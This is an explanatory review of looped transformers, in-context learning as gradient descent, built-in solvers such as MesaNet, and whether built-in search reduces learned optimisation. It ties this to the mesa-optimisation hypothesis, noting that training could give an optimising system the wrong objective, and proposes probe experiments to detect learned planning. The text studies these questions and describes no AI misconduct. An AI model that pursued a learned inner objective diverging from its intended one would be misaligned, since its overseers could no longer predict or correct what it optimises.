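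Repeating the layers reduces the error only if the squares add up to less than 10, which is twice the sum that best suits the step size. Above 10, each step increases the error.

Separate layers have an advantage here because each can have its own step size. Three layers with step sizes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.125 solve all three prompts exactly, because for each prompt one of the layers removes the whole error. A loop that repeats the 0.2 step three times leaves 22% of the error on two of the prompts. Sharing weights makes the repeated calculation easier to specify, but it can make each step less effective.

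When each input is a list of numbers, a matrix called a preconditioner replaces the single step size. It can make the steps longer in directions where the inputs vary little and shorter where they vary a lot. The covariance matrix of a prompt's inputs describes how much they vary and how they vary together, and its inverse is the ideal preconditioner for that prompt. A network with fixed weights has to use the same preconditioner for every prompt.

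### What training finds with linear attention

*Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results for a single layer. In their first paper on the subject, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on regression problems and found that it learned to take one step of gradient descent. Several later papers proved that a single layer of this kind can't do better.

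A model that predicts the next item in a sequence, as in their 2023 paper, has to construct the regression problem before it can solve it. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, with 4 as the new query. If the model first pairs each item with its successor, later layers can fit *w* as before, and their predictions move towards 8.

For networks that take several steps, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved what the best weights are. They analysed one layer of linear attention that runs *L* times. The weights with the lowest average error make it carry out exactly *L* steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the whole input distribution. The proof relies on strong assumptions:

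- The block contains nothing except linear attention, and most of its weights are fixed in advance. Training can choose only the preconditioner and one additional vector, which turns out to be zero in the best solution.
- The inputs and the true weights come from matched normal distributions, and the labels contain no noise.
- The error is an average over all possible prompts, not over a finite training set.
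- Each prompt contains a very large number of examples *n*. If each input has *d* numbers, the condition is 8*Ld*²/√*n* ≤ 1/2²ᴸ.

With ten numbers per input and only two rounds, the last condition requires about 655 million examples in every prompt. The paper's experiments worked with far fewer, in one case with fewer examples than numbers per input, so the condition probably reflects the method of proof more than the network.

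In a second theorem, Gatmiry and colleagues proved that training with an idealised form of gradient descent, which takes infinitely small steps, gets close to the best weights. This wasn't obvious, because the error does not fall smoothly towards a single lowest point and a looped network lacks the surplus of weights that often makes training easier. For this theorem they also set the additional vector to zero and assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance.

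The first assumption matters most for the question of learned optimisation. Ott's derivation shows that when the additional vector is zero, every preconditioner makes the network perform a form of preconditioned gradient descent. Training only has to find good step sizes for an optimiser that the restrictions have largely built in. This is a much weaker result than finding gradient descent among many other algorithms, and is close to designing a layer to solve an optimisation problem.

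In experiments with ten numbers per input, one layer run *L* times reached about the same error as *L* separate layers, so sharing the weights made little difference in this setting. Running more rounds lowered the error.

Looping did have one clear benefit. Networks trained with two or five rounds kept improving when the researchers ran them for many more, even on inputs with a different covariance matrix, whereas a stack of separate layers can't be run past its last layer. This is good evidence that the looped network had learned a procedure that converges on the answer, and not just a calculation that happens to be accurate after the number of rounds used in training. Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that a trained network can handle inputs from another distribution, provided that the inputs' variance in every direction stays above zero and below about twice its value in training, which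 is the same upper limit as in the toy case.

### A gap in the proof

The theorem about the best weights did not establish that several steps were better than one. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out that the original analysis could guarantee a final error only of the order of

*d*⁵ᐟ² × *L* × 4ᴸ / √*n*

whereas a single step achieves an error of the order of *d*²/*n*, which is smaller for every choice of *d*, *n* and *L*. With ten numbers per input, 1,000 examples and three rounds, the two expressions come to about 1,900 and 0.1 if we ignore constant factors. Always predicting zero would give an error of 10, so the guarantee for the loop is useless at this size. It also gets worse with every added round, although the networks in the experiments got better.

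The weakness came from a loose estimate in the proof, which has to bound how far a single prompt's covariance matrix strays from its average. The calculation raises this deviation to high powers. Huang and colleagues used a sharper bound on large deviations. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of rounds, their guaranteed error shrinks like (*d*/*n*)ᴸ, so each round reduces it further when there are many more examples than numbers per input. A number of rounds proportional to log *d* is enough to make the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/*d*. This restores looping's advantage over a single step, at least for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The result compares looping with one layer used once, not with a stack of *L* separate layers.

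Ott found that shared weights can also change which method is best. With two rounds, two numbers per input and fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best preconditioner only scales the gradient. With 15 or more examples, it also rotates the gradient, so each step moves slightly to one side of the direction of steepest descent. Previous work on separate layers had found solutions whose preconditioners differ only in scale, without rotation. In numerical experiments with larger networks, rotation also appeared once there were enough examples. The loop still uses gradient information to reduce an error, but "gradient descent" can be a slightly misleading name for what it does.

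### Looping an ordinary transformer block

Yang and colleagues tested looping in a more realistic architecture, without fixing any weights in advance. They used the GPT-2 design, with softmax attention and the usual feedforward parts, and compared a standard 12-layer network (9.48 million weights) with a single looped layer (0.79 million).

On linear regression with 20 numbers per input, the looped network matched the standard one and came close to least squares, the exact method for such problems, but it needed more steps. It performed worse when trained with 12 rounds, the same depth as the standard network, and the researchers settled on 20 rounds. In another comparison, a single looped layer needed about 20 rounds to match an ordinary transformer with eight layers, so looping reduced the number of weights but not the amount of computation.

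The researchers also trained networks on three harder kinds of rule, each with 20 numbers per input:

| Rule behind the examples | Rounds in training | Looped network compared with the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of the 20 numbers relevant | 20 | Better |
| Decision tree with four levels of questions | 70 | Similar or better |
| Small neural network with 100 hidden units | 12 | Similar |

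For the first kind of rule, the average squared error after 40 examples was 0.0017 for the standard network and 0.0006 for the looped one. Lasso, a standard method that favours rules with few relevant numbers, reached 0.0001, but the looped network did better than Lasso with fewer than ten examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that shared weights favour simple solutions, which helps when the true rule is simple. The looped network also learned linear regression from fewer distinct training prompts than the standard network.

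This supports part of the argument about weight sharing, since adding steps without adding weights seems to favour a compact general method. But the training setup also contributed to the result. The researchers added the original prompt back into the activations before every round. Without this, the error grew rapidly once the network ran for more rounds than in training. They also scored the output after each of the last several rounds (for example, the last 15 of 20), which directly rewards a network for reaching the answer and staying there. A loop trained without these measures might not settle into a stable procedure.

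To study the procedure itself, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to read two quantities from the activations. In the toy case, these would be the sum 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, which determines the first gradient step, and the final answer, *w* = 2. In the looped network, both became easier to read with every round. In the standard network, they were easiest to read at around the tenth layer, after which the activations shifted towards other information. The looped network therefore seems to refine one estimate throughout, but many iterative methods would produce this pattern, so the probes can't show that it uses gradient descent.

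Other tests suggest that the looped network had not learned a general regression algorithm. With 40 noise-free examples, least squares had a squared error below 10⁻¹³, while the looped network's error levelled off much higher. The looped network did better than the standard one when inputs varied more in some directions than they had in training, but worse when every input was three times as large. Tripling the inputs makes their squares nine times as large, so a method with a fixed step size would overshoot badly. The researchers instead attribute the worse performance to the preference for simple solutions, and they concede that the network emulates an algorithm only on the kind of inputs it was trained on.

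### Writing down each gradient step

A chain of thought is another way to repeat a layer, and Huang and colleagues studied it in the same kind of simplified model. Their network has to output the weights of the rule instead of a prediction for a query. In the toy case it would write 1, read that back along with the examples, write 1.5, and so on. It adds each new estimate to the end of the input, as a list of numbers rather than words, and leaves the examples unchanged, whereas a looped network changes the labels and stores no weights.

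Without written steps, one layer of linear attention can again do no better than a single gradient step. For 20 examples with ten numbers each, the formula in the paper gives a minimum error of about 1.8, compared with 5 for answering zero every time. Written steps let the same layer take many gradient steps, and a number of steps proportional to log *d* makes the error very small if there are somewhat more examples than the *d* numbers in each input.

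Huang and colleagues also proved that training can find such weights. As in the looped case, the theorem assumes linear attention, an average over all possible prompts and a convenient starting point, in which the parts of the network that gradient descent doesn't need are zero. Their experiments dropped this last assumption and started all the weights at random values. After training, the only sizeable weights left were those that carry out the gradient step. The error was close to zero with ten written steps and continued to fall as the number of steps rose to 40.

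Unlike the theorem about looped networks, this experiment required training to find the structure, but it is weaker evidence of a learned optimiser than it first appears. At every step except the last, where the target was the true weights, the researchers trained the network to reproduce the next estimate that gradient descent would have produced. The experiment therefore shows that one layer can learn gradient descent by imitation, but not that a network rewarded only for its final answer would learn it.

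During training, the network always continues from a correct estimate, but afterwards it continues from its own, so small errors could build up from one step to the next. The researchers proved that these errors stay under control, even if the network writes more steps than it did in training or receives inputs with a moderately different covariance matrix. Gradient descent helps because each step moves towards the answer from wherever the previous one ended, which partly corrects earlier mistakes.

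### A faster method without a loop

Ordinary transformers may learn methods that need far fewer steps than gradient descent. Gatmiry and colleagues cite experiments by Fu and colleagues (2023), who observed that transformers can learn to emulate methods such as Newton's.

The toy case shows the difference. The exact answer is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of inputs times labels and 5 is the sum of squared inputs. One version of Newton's method finds 1/5 without dividing. It starts from a guess *m* and repeatedly replaces it with *m*(2 − 5*m*), after which *w* is 10*m*. If *m* starts at 0.1, both methods begin from *w* = 1:

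| Further steps | *w* by gradient descent | *w* by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step. Newton's method squares the relative error, so 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. It is a second-order method because it also uses the error's curvature, which is 5 in this case.

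This finding weakens the case for a simple link between repetition and stronger optimisation. A network can learn an iterative method without shared weights, and a stack of separate layers may learn a more powerful one than the loop in Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem. That loop couldn't have learned Newton's method, because its fixed weights allow only gradient steps. A less restricted loop could run Newton's method, which also repeats a single formula. What a looped network learns depends on the contents of the repeated block as well as on the repetition.

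It also matters which examples the network can read at each repetition. A looped transformer can reread all of them in every round, while a recurrent network that reads them in order has one update for each. If the recurrent network takes a gradient step of size 0.1 after each example in the toy case, *w* goes to 0.2 and then to 0.92, and then no examples are left. It could do much better by keeping two running totals, which reach 5 and 10, and dividing the second by the first at the end. For inputs of 20 numbers, it would have to keep 230 running totals and solve 20 equations. Such a network would use its memory to summarise the examples, and would still need sequential steps for the final calculation.

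### Would a language model learn this from text?

The networks in these studies were trained on prompts of numerical examples. Each prompt used a new rule, and the training score directly rewarded fitting that rule. Language models learn to predict ordinary text, and their in-context learning may work differently.

One reason for doubt is that the examples don't always have to be right. Ott cites work by Min and colleagues (2022), who found that the format of the examples often matters more to a language model than whether their answers are correct. Wrong answers would strongly affect a model that fitted a rule to its examples. If the second example in the toy case were 2 → −4, the best weight would change from 2 to −1.2. A model whose predictions don't change is probably using the examples to recognise a task it learned in training. Researchers have also identified attention heads that continue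 a pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence, which requires no fitting.

Defenders of the gradient descent account can reply that recognising a task and fitting a rule are not always different processes. Some researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs up which task the examples come from. When the task is to estimate an unknown average, this gives exactly the same numbers as a gradient step. The reply works for simple cases like that one, but it gives less support to the claim that successive layers improve an estimate step by step, because a model could recognise a familiar task without improving its answer gradually.

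Another reply is that linear attention is a reasonable stand-in for the full architecture. Ott reports that Ahn and colleagues found several peculiarities that the two share in training, including which training methods work best. These similarities justify using linear attention to study how transformers train, but they do not show which algorithm a language model learns from text. Hill, Eyre and Creager dispute the explanation even for transformers trained on regression.

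Ott tested whether the result about rotation holds in two real language models, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so if the result held, its attention weights should contain a larger rotational part than BERT's. Ott found no significant difference. The rotation also seemed to disappear from the simplified model once training could adjust all its weights, and Ott concludes that it may be specific to the theoretical setting. The test measured a side effect of shared weights, so a language model with repeated layers could still carry out gradient steps without a larger rotational part.

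## Does building an optimiser into the architecture remove the need for a learned one?

The looped networks in Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem could do little except gradient descent, because it was largely built into their architecture. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that deliberately building in an optimiser could reduce the need for a learned one. The designers would write the search procedure by hand, and the network would supply only the objective the search uses to rank candidates. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a game and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. A stronger built-in search should leave less optimisation for the network to learn.

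The hypothesis assumes that built-in and learned search would do the same work. In the paper's toy model, giving every instance a fixed number of extra bits of optimisation would not change the best amount of learned optimisation, because the next learned bit would help as much as before. Learned search loses its value only if it would mostly find what the built-in search already finds. A short built-in search could make learned search more valuable. For example, choosing between two Sokoban pushes requires a way to tell which one leaves the level solvable, and that can require planning many moves ahead.

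Even if a built-in optimiser removes the need for a learned one, the system as a whole still optimises. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, an agent with a tree search built into its network, as an optimiser by design. Its developers know where the search takes place, but training could still give it the wrong objective.

### Who supplies the algorithm and the objective

The algorithm and the objective can each come from the designer or from training:

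- The designer fixes both. For example, an A* search for Sokoban solutions uses the exact rules of the game and stops when every box is on a target.
- The designer fixes the algorithm, and training shapes the objective. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search, but a trained network estimates how good each position is. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game and MuZero with a model that it has learned, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.
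- Training finds both. The recurrent Sokoban player is the best example, although its objective is hard to locate.

Thinker falls between a built-in optimiser and a learned one, because training determines which moves it tries out in its model of the game. Chung and colleagues therefore call its planning learned and MuZero's handcrafted.

### A layer that solves a regression problem

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built an optimiser into a language model in the same way as in AlphaZero, with a fixed algorithm and an objective that training shapes. Like an attention layer, each of its "mesa layers" computes three lists of numbers from every token: a key, a value and a query. The layer treats each key as an input and the matching value as the correct output. It fits a linear rule *W* to all the pairs so far and applies the rule to the current query. The best *W* is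 the one that minimises

½ Σᵢ *ζᵢ*‖*vᵢ* − *Wkᵢ*‖² + ½ Tr(*WΛWᵀ*)

where *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the keys and values. The weights *ζᵢ* let the layer gradually forget old pairs, and *Λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large entries in *W*.

In the earlier toy case, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The layer keeps only the running totals 10 and 5, so without forgetting or a penalty it outputs 10/5 × 3 = 6. A penalty of strength 1 would change the output to 10/(5 + 1) × 3 = 5.

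With longer keys, the division becomes a system of linear equations. The layer solves it with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step. The researchers trained MesaNet with 30 steps for every solution. When they let the trained layers stop once the remaining error fell below a set tolerance, the layers took about nine steps on average and the predictions were equally good.

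The number of steps a layer needs depends on the text. In one or two heads of each layer, the equations become harder to solve as the text gets longer. Reducing the number of steps everywhere therefore harmed predictions late in the text the most. The stopping rule lets a MesaNet layer take more steps on a harder problem, which an ordinary stack of layers cannot do.

Training sets the keys, values and queries, the rate of forgetting and the strength of the penalty. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore relate their work to mesa-optimisation, but note that training discovers the objectives, not the optimisers. The designers also fixed the general form of the objective, a squared error that every layer minimises.

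The researchers compared MesaNet with other recurrent models of a billion weights, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The table gives some of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Average perplexity on six text collections | Reasoning that needs long context | Recall of facts from the text | Unscrambling words from 100 examples |
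|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 41.6% | 37.7% | 4.2% |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 43.9% | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |

MesaNet did best in every column, though often by a small margin, and it used more computation per token. A transformer with the same overall design had about the same perplexity but recalled far more, at 52.3%. The built-in solver therefore makes a recurrent model somewhat better, but these scores don't show whether the rest of the network learned to optimise less.

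### One formula for several recurrent layers

Several other recurrent layers also treat their state as a small model that they fit to the text. MesaNet solves for the best model at every token, while the others take one gradient step at a time. If *W* is the state and *ℓₜ* the error on the latest data, then

*Wₜ* = *γₜWₜ₋₁* − *βₜ*∇*ℓₜ*(*Wₜ₋₁*)

where *γₜ* determines how much of the old state to keep and *βₜ* is the step size. The layers differ mainly in the error they use and in how they take the step:

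| Layer | How it updates the state | *w* in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Adds the value times the key, whatever the current prediction | 1 |
| DeltaNet | Takes a step on the squared error of the latest pair | 0.92 |
| Test-time training layer | Takes a step on a batch of pairs, often with a small neural network as the inner model | 1 |
| Titans | Does the same with momentum, so each step also repeats part of the previous one | 1.02 |
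| Mesa layer | Minimises the squared error on all pairs so far | 2 |

The last column assumes a step size of 0.1, a starting value of 0, a linear inner model, and no forgetting or penalty. The test-time training layer processes both pairs as one batch, while Titans processes them one at a time and adds half of the previous step to the current one.

In all these layers the designers wrote the update rule, but the network may not use it as they intended. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) took two models with test-time training layers and retrained them from scratch, reversing the gradient step so that each update increased the inner error. Performance hardly changed. The language model's perplexity went from 16.43 to 16.19, and the image classifier's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.61%.

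The toy case shows how this is possible. Both models use an objective that rewards a large product of prediction and value, so a normal step adds 0.1 × value × key to *w*, and a reversed step subtracts it. If the rest of the network learns to supply the values −2 and −4 instead of 2 and 4, the two sign changes cancel. The reversed network may therefore still be fitting the original problem with the signs of its values flipped. A reversed step on a squared error, as in DeltaNet, would be harder to cancel because it also amplifies the rule already stored.

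Liu and colleagues also gave trained models extra inner steps. The inner error fell, but the models performed worse at their tasks. This is weaker evidence against the named objective, since the models had trained with fewer steps and the rest of the network had not adapted to the change.

They explain this by arguing that such layers are a form of linear attention, which they prove for inner models whose last layer is linear and has no bias term. When they removed the extra components one by one until only plain linear attention remained, the language model's perplexity rose only from 16.43 to 16.80. Titans satisfies the conditions of the proof, but they did not test Titans. If a network uses its built-in optimiser mainly to mix information from different tokens, there is little reason to expect the optimiser to replace learned search.

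### Any update can be written as a gradient step

In the layers above, the designers started from an objective and derived an update. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, start from the updates of existing looped transformers and rewrite them as optimisation. Let *y* be the state and *F* the repeated block, so that each round replaces *y* with *F*(*y*). They call the block's output a target, *t* = *F*(*y*), and define the objective as minus the product of *y* and *t*. If *t* is held fixed, the gradient with respect to *y* is −*t*. A gradient step of size 1, with a weight decay of 1 that erases the old state, then gives

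*y* − (−*t* + *y*) = *t* = *F*(*y*)

This is the original loop. The derivation assumes only that the output of *F* has the same shape as the state, so it holds for a trained transformer, a counter that adds one, or a random scrambling of the numbers.

Suppose the block multiplies its input by −2. Starting from 1, the state becomes −2, then 4, then −8. On this reading, every round is a perfect gradient step that lands exactly on its target. But the distance between the state and its next target grows from 3 to 6 to 12, so the process never settles. The calculation does not show this because it treats the target as fixed during each step, when the target actually depends on the state and changes in the next round.

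The objective therefore only redescribes the update, much like a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and doesn't help us predict anything.

Researchers should be able to state an independent inner objective without first computing the update. The objective should stay the same from round to round, the state should score better on it over time even after a disturbance, and changing it should redirect the computation. For a loop that has learned gradient descent, the squared error on the examples in a regression prompt meets these conditions. A target that the block itself produces in each round does not meet them on its own.

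Huang, Jiang and colleagues use the optimisation view to design better loops. They do not claim to have discovered such an objective, and they note that the local objective differs from the loss that trains the model. The view also constrains how a loop writes to its state. If the block reads the state through a matrix, a gradient step has to write the result back through that matrix's transpose. Two existing designs, Parcae and HyperLoop, do not do this.

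Changing Parcae and HyperLoop to satisfy the rule slightly raised their average accuracy on common-sense questions, from 59.14% to 59.29% for Parcae and from 58.93% to 59.47% for HyperLoop, although HyperLoop's score fell by more than three points on one test. The researchers then designed OperLoop, which corrects the difference between state and target and uses step sizes that can only shrink. On six measures of mathematics, coding and reasoning, it averaged 25.58%, compared with 23.89% for a network without loops that used the same training computation and nearly twice as many weights. On common-sense questions, it scored lower than that network, at 59.77% against 62.19%.

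Without the correction term, OperLoop's average on the six measures fell to 24.84%, and with a constant step size it fell to 24.40%. These experiments suggest that optimisation theory is a useful source of ideas for designing loops. They do not show what the trained blocks compute, because a design can work well even if its targets express no consistent goal.

### The evidence from systems with built-in search

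A direct test of the 2019 hypothesis would measure learned planning in networks that differ only in whether they have a built-in optimiser. No published experiment seems to do this, but some existing results come close.

Chung and colleagues compared agents with and without built-in search, but they predicted MuZero's moves from its tree search, not from its network's activations. Their result therefore doesn't show whether MuZero's network plans less than a network that plays without built-in search.

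Leela's chess network has learned to look ahead even though it normally works with a tree search. This rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that built-in search leaves nothing to learn. Training the network to imitate that search may even have encouraged the look-ahead. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes similar training for MuZero. Built-in search could therefore reduce the need for learned planning during play but encourage it during training.

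The nearest comparison for built-in solvers is in the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, which introduced the original mesa layer. They argued that if ordinary transformers fit a model gradually over many layers, a layer that does the fitting in one step should improve them. They studied a transformer with seven ordinary attention layers alongside a hybrid with one ordinary layer and one mesa layer. In both, the first layer learned to pair each item with its predecessor. But the hybrid's only other attention layer was the mesa layer, so the hybrid had little room to learn a second optimiser even if one would have been useful.

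### An experiment that would decide it

Sokoban would suit a direct test, because researchers already know what learned planning looks like there. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) provides a template. It compares versions of MuZero that use search to choose moves during training, to produce the network's training targets, or for both, and a full version that also searches during evaluation. An adapted design could train the same network in four ways:

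| Version | Does search choose the moves? | Does the network learn to imitate the search? | Learned planning, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No | No | Baseline |
| Search for acting only | Yes | No | Less than the baseline |
| Search for teaching only | No | Yes | Possibly more than the baseline |
| Search for both | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the two effects oppose each other |

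The search should use the exact rules of the game, so that errors in a learned model don't weaken it. Researchers would also vary the number of positions the search can examine. After training, they would switch the search off and apply the probes of Bush and colleagues to the network's activations, on the same levels for every version. Interventions would then show whether the network's evaluations and moves depend on the plans the probes find.

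*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist that covers most of the signs to look for, such as plans that reach several moves ahead, improve with each tick and change when a route is blocked. If these signs weakened steadily as the built-in search used to choose actions became stronger, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If they stayed the same, developers could not rely on built-in search to prevent learned search.

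A similar test for built-in solvers would take fewer resources. Researchers could train two seven-layer transformers on the same regression sequences, with a mesa layer replacing one attention layer in one of them, and measure how much each of the other layers improves the prediction. If the hypothesis is correct, those layers would improve it less in the network with the built-in solver.

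## What do language models do with extra steps, hidden or written?

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on tasks that reward planning or model fitting fairly directly. Language models instead learn mainly by predicting text. They can take extra steps that are hidden, through latent reasoning, or written, as a chain of thought.

### A language model with a loop in the middle

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers turn the text into activations, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers predict the next word. With 32 rounds, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The state that the block updates starts as random numbers, and the block receives the first two layers' output again in every round. The researchers compare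 this repeated input to gradient descent, which also needs the data at every step, but nothing requires the trained block to compute a gradient.

During training, the number of rounds varied at random around an average of about 32, so the model had to make usable predictions after few rounds as well as many. In an earlier, failed run, the network learned to ignore the state from the previous round, and its predictions were just as good after 1 round as after 32. A model with a loop may therefore not learn to use it. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the layers normalise their activations and lowering the learning rate.

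The final model depends heavily on its loop. With one round, it solves none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, even when it writes out its reasoning. With 32 rounds, it solves 34.8% under a strict check of the answer's format and 42.1% under a lenient one. Easier tests need fewer rounds. On a set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 rounds with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50. The model may be using the extra rounds to extract a rule from the examples, as a regression loop does, or to find and compare the relevant ones.

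### More rounds than in training

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. After each round, a small added component called the exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. The training loss weights each round's prediction loss by the probability of stopping there, and includes a term that keeps the gate from always stopping at the last round.

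The researchers started with eight rounds but switched to four because training became unstable. They tested the finished models with one to eight rounds. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems in mathematics and science. The "Thinking" versions also write out their reasoning.

| Rounds | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench |
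|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 (as in training) | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

A model trained with four rounds may spread its work over all of them, so low scores after one round don't prove that the problems need a loop. The decline after the fourth round is more informative. It is slight on MMLU, where the model only chooses an answer, and steep for the larger model on OlympiadBench, perhaps because small errors accumulate over a long written solution.

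Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found a similar limit in looped models with up to 1.3 billion weights. After *T* rounds, the prediction error of a model that trained with an average of *μ* rounds is close to

error = floor + *Z* × e^(−*zT*/*μ*)

where the researchers fit *Z* and *z* to the data. The floor depends on the training, and extra rounds can't lower it. A model that trained with twice as many rounds also needs twice as many to get equally close to its own floor. The looped networks that learned linear regression behaved differently, since they continued to approach the right answer long after their usual number of rounds. Language models seem to learn a procedure of roughly the length they practised.

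Looped models are also difficult to train. Prairie and colleagues traced the difficulty to how each round passes on its state. If we ignore the nonlinear part of the block, each round multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds the input. If the matrix scales a value by a factor of 1.1 each round, the value is 21 times as large after 32 rounds, while a factor of 0.9 leaves about 3% of it. In the unstable training runs, the models had learned factors of 1 or more. The researchers' modified design, Parcae, forces the factors below 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, compared with one for the unmodified design. However, factors below 1 make stored values fade unless the rest of the block renews them.

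Time and memory also limit the number of rounds. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each round adds the delay of another pass through the block, and that standard implementations store a separate set of attention data for each round. Ouro can avoid most of this storage by keeping only the last round's data for earlier words while it writes. Its GSM8K score then hardly changes (78.85% instead of 78.92%), but falls to 18.73% if it keeps only the first round's data. To write later words, Ouro therefore needs the result of the earlier computation but can do without most of the intermediate stages.

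### Is repetition the cause of the gains?

Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that runs its middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems under the strict check, while the twin solved 1.8%. But the looped model had 132 layers of computation and the twin had 8, so the comparison shows the value of depth without isolating the effect of repeating the same weights. The researchers also report that the looped model's advantage is especially large on hard tasks such as the ARC Challenge science questions. Their figures support this for GSM8K, but the advantage on ARC Challenge was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 on SciQ, an easier test of scientific facts.

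Parcae's main comparison has a similar problem. With 1.3 billion weights each and the same training text, Parcae averaged 28.4 on a set of benchmarks and an ordinary transformer averaged 25.5. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it does about 3.3 times as many layer computations. Prairie and colleagues therefore also compared looped and unlooped models given equal training computation, which meant the unlooped ones were trained on more text. At 140 million weights, the looped models scored slightly lower with the smallest budget (7.6 against 7.9) and higher with the largest (16.2 against 15.0). At a large enough budget, then, repeating layers was a better use of computation than training on more text.

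A small experiment by Zhu and colleagues isolates repetition better. The networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23, such as (*a* × *b*) + *c*, without writing any intermediate results. All four networks in the table apply 12 layers in sequence but differ in how many have their own weights. The columns give accuracy on expressions of three lengths.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
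|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

On the longest expressions, three layers looped to a depth of twelve did far better than twelve separate layers. This supports the argument that shared weights steer training towards compact procedures that work at every step. The six-layer loop gained almost nothing, so the size of the block matters too. In another experiment, looped and unlooped networks memorised about the same number of facts, roughly two bits per weight, so looping seems to improve how a network combines facts rather than how many it can store.

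However, evaluating an expression doesn't require search, and neither did tracking the shuffled cups. The experiment is good evidence that repetition favours reusable procedures, but it doesn't show how often those procedures are optimisers.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

Two very small networks attracted attention in 2025 because they seemed to show that recurrence could replace size. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights and two recurrent parts that update at different speeds. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million weights and uses a single two-layer network. Both repeatedly revise a proposed answer to a Sudoku, a maze or a puzzle from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

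ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model produced its scores. The model has an inner recurrence between two parts that run at different speeds, and an outer loop that feeds the answer and state back for further refinement. Replacing the two parts with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered accuracy only from 39.0% to 35.7%, so the two-speed design that gave the model its name contributed little. Without the outer loop's refinement, accuracy was about 19%.

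The outer loop is a form of state and iteration, so these results don't count against iteration. However, ARC Prize found that refinement mattered most during training, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from helping gradient descent find good weights. The model also trains on example pairs from the puzzles it later has to solve, so the base optimiser does some of the fitting that a network might otherwise do at run time.

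Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on difficult Sudokus agree with the arithmetic experiment. A two-layer network solved about 87% of them, while a four-layer network with half as many repetitions solved about 80%. Search suits Sudoku, but a network can also solve many grids by repeatedly eliminating impossible digits, so a high score doesn't show whether it ever tries a digit, finds a contradiction and goes back.

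### What happens between the rounds

Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's state over many rounds. For many words, the state settled at a fixed point, where further rounds don't change it. For others, such as the number 3 in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it moved in a repeating orbit. For a few, it drifted steadily in one direction, and the model could conceivably use this drift to count rounds. The same pattern appeared from different random starting states.

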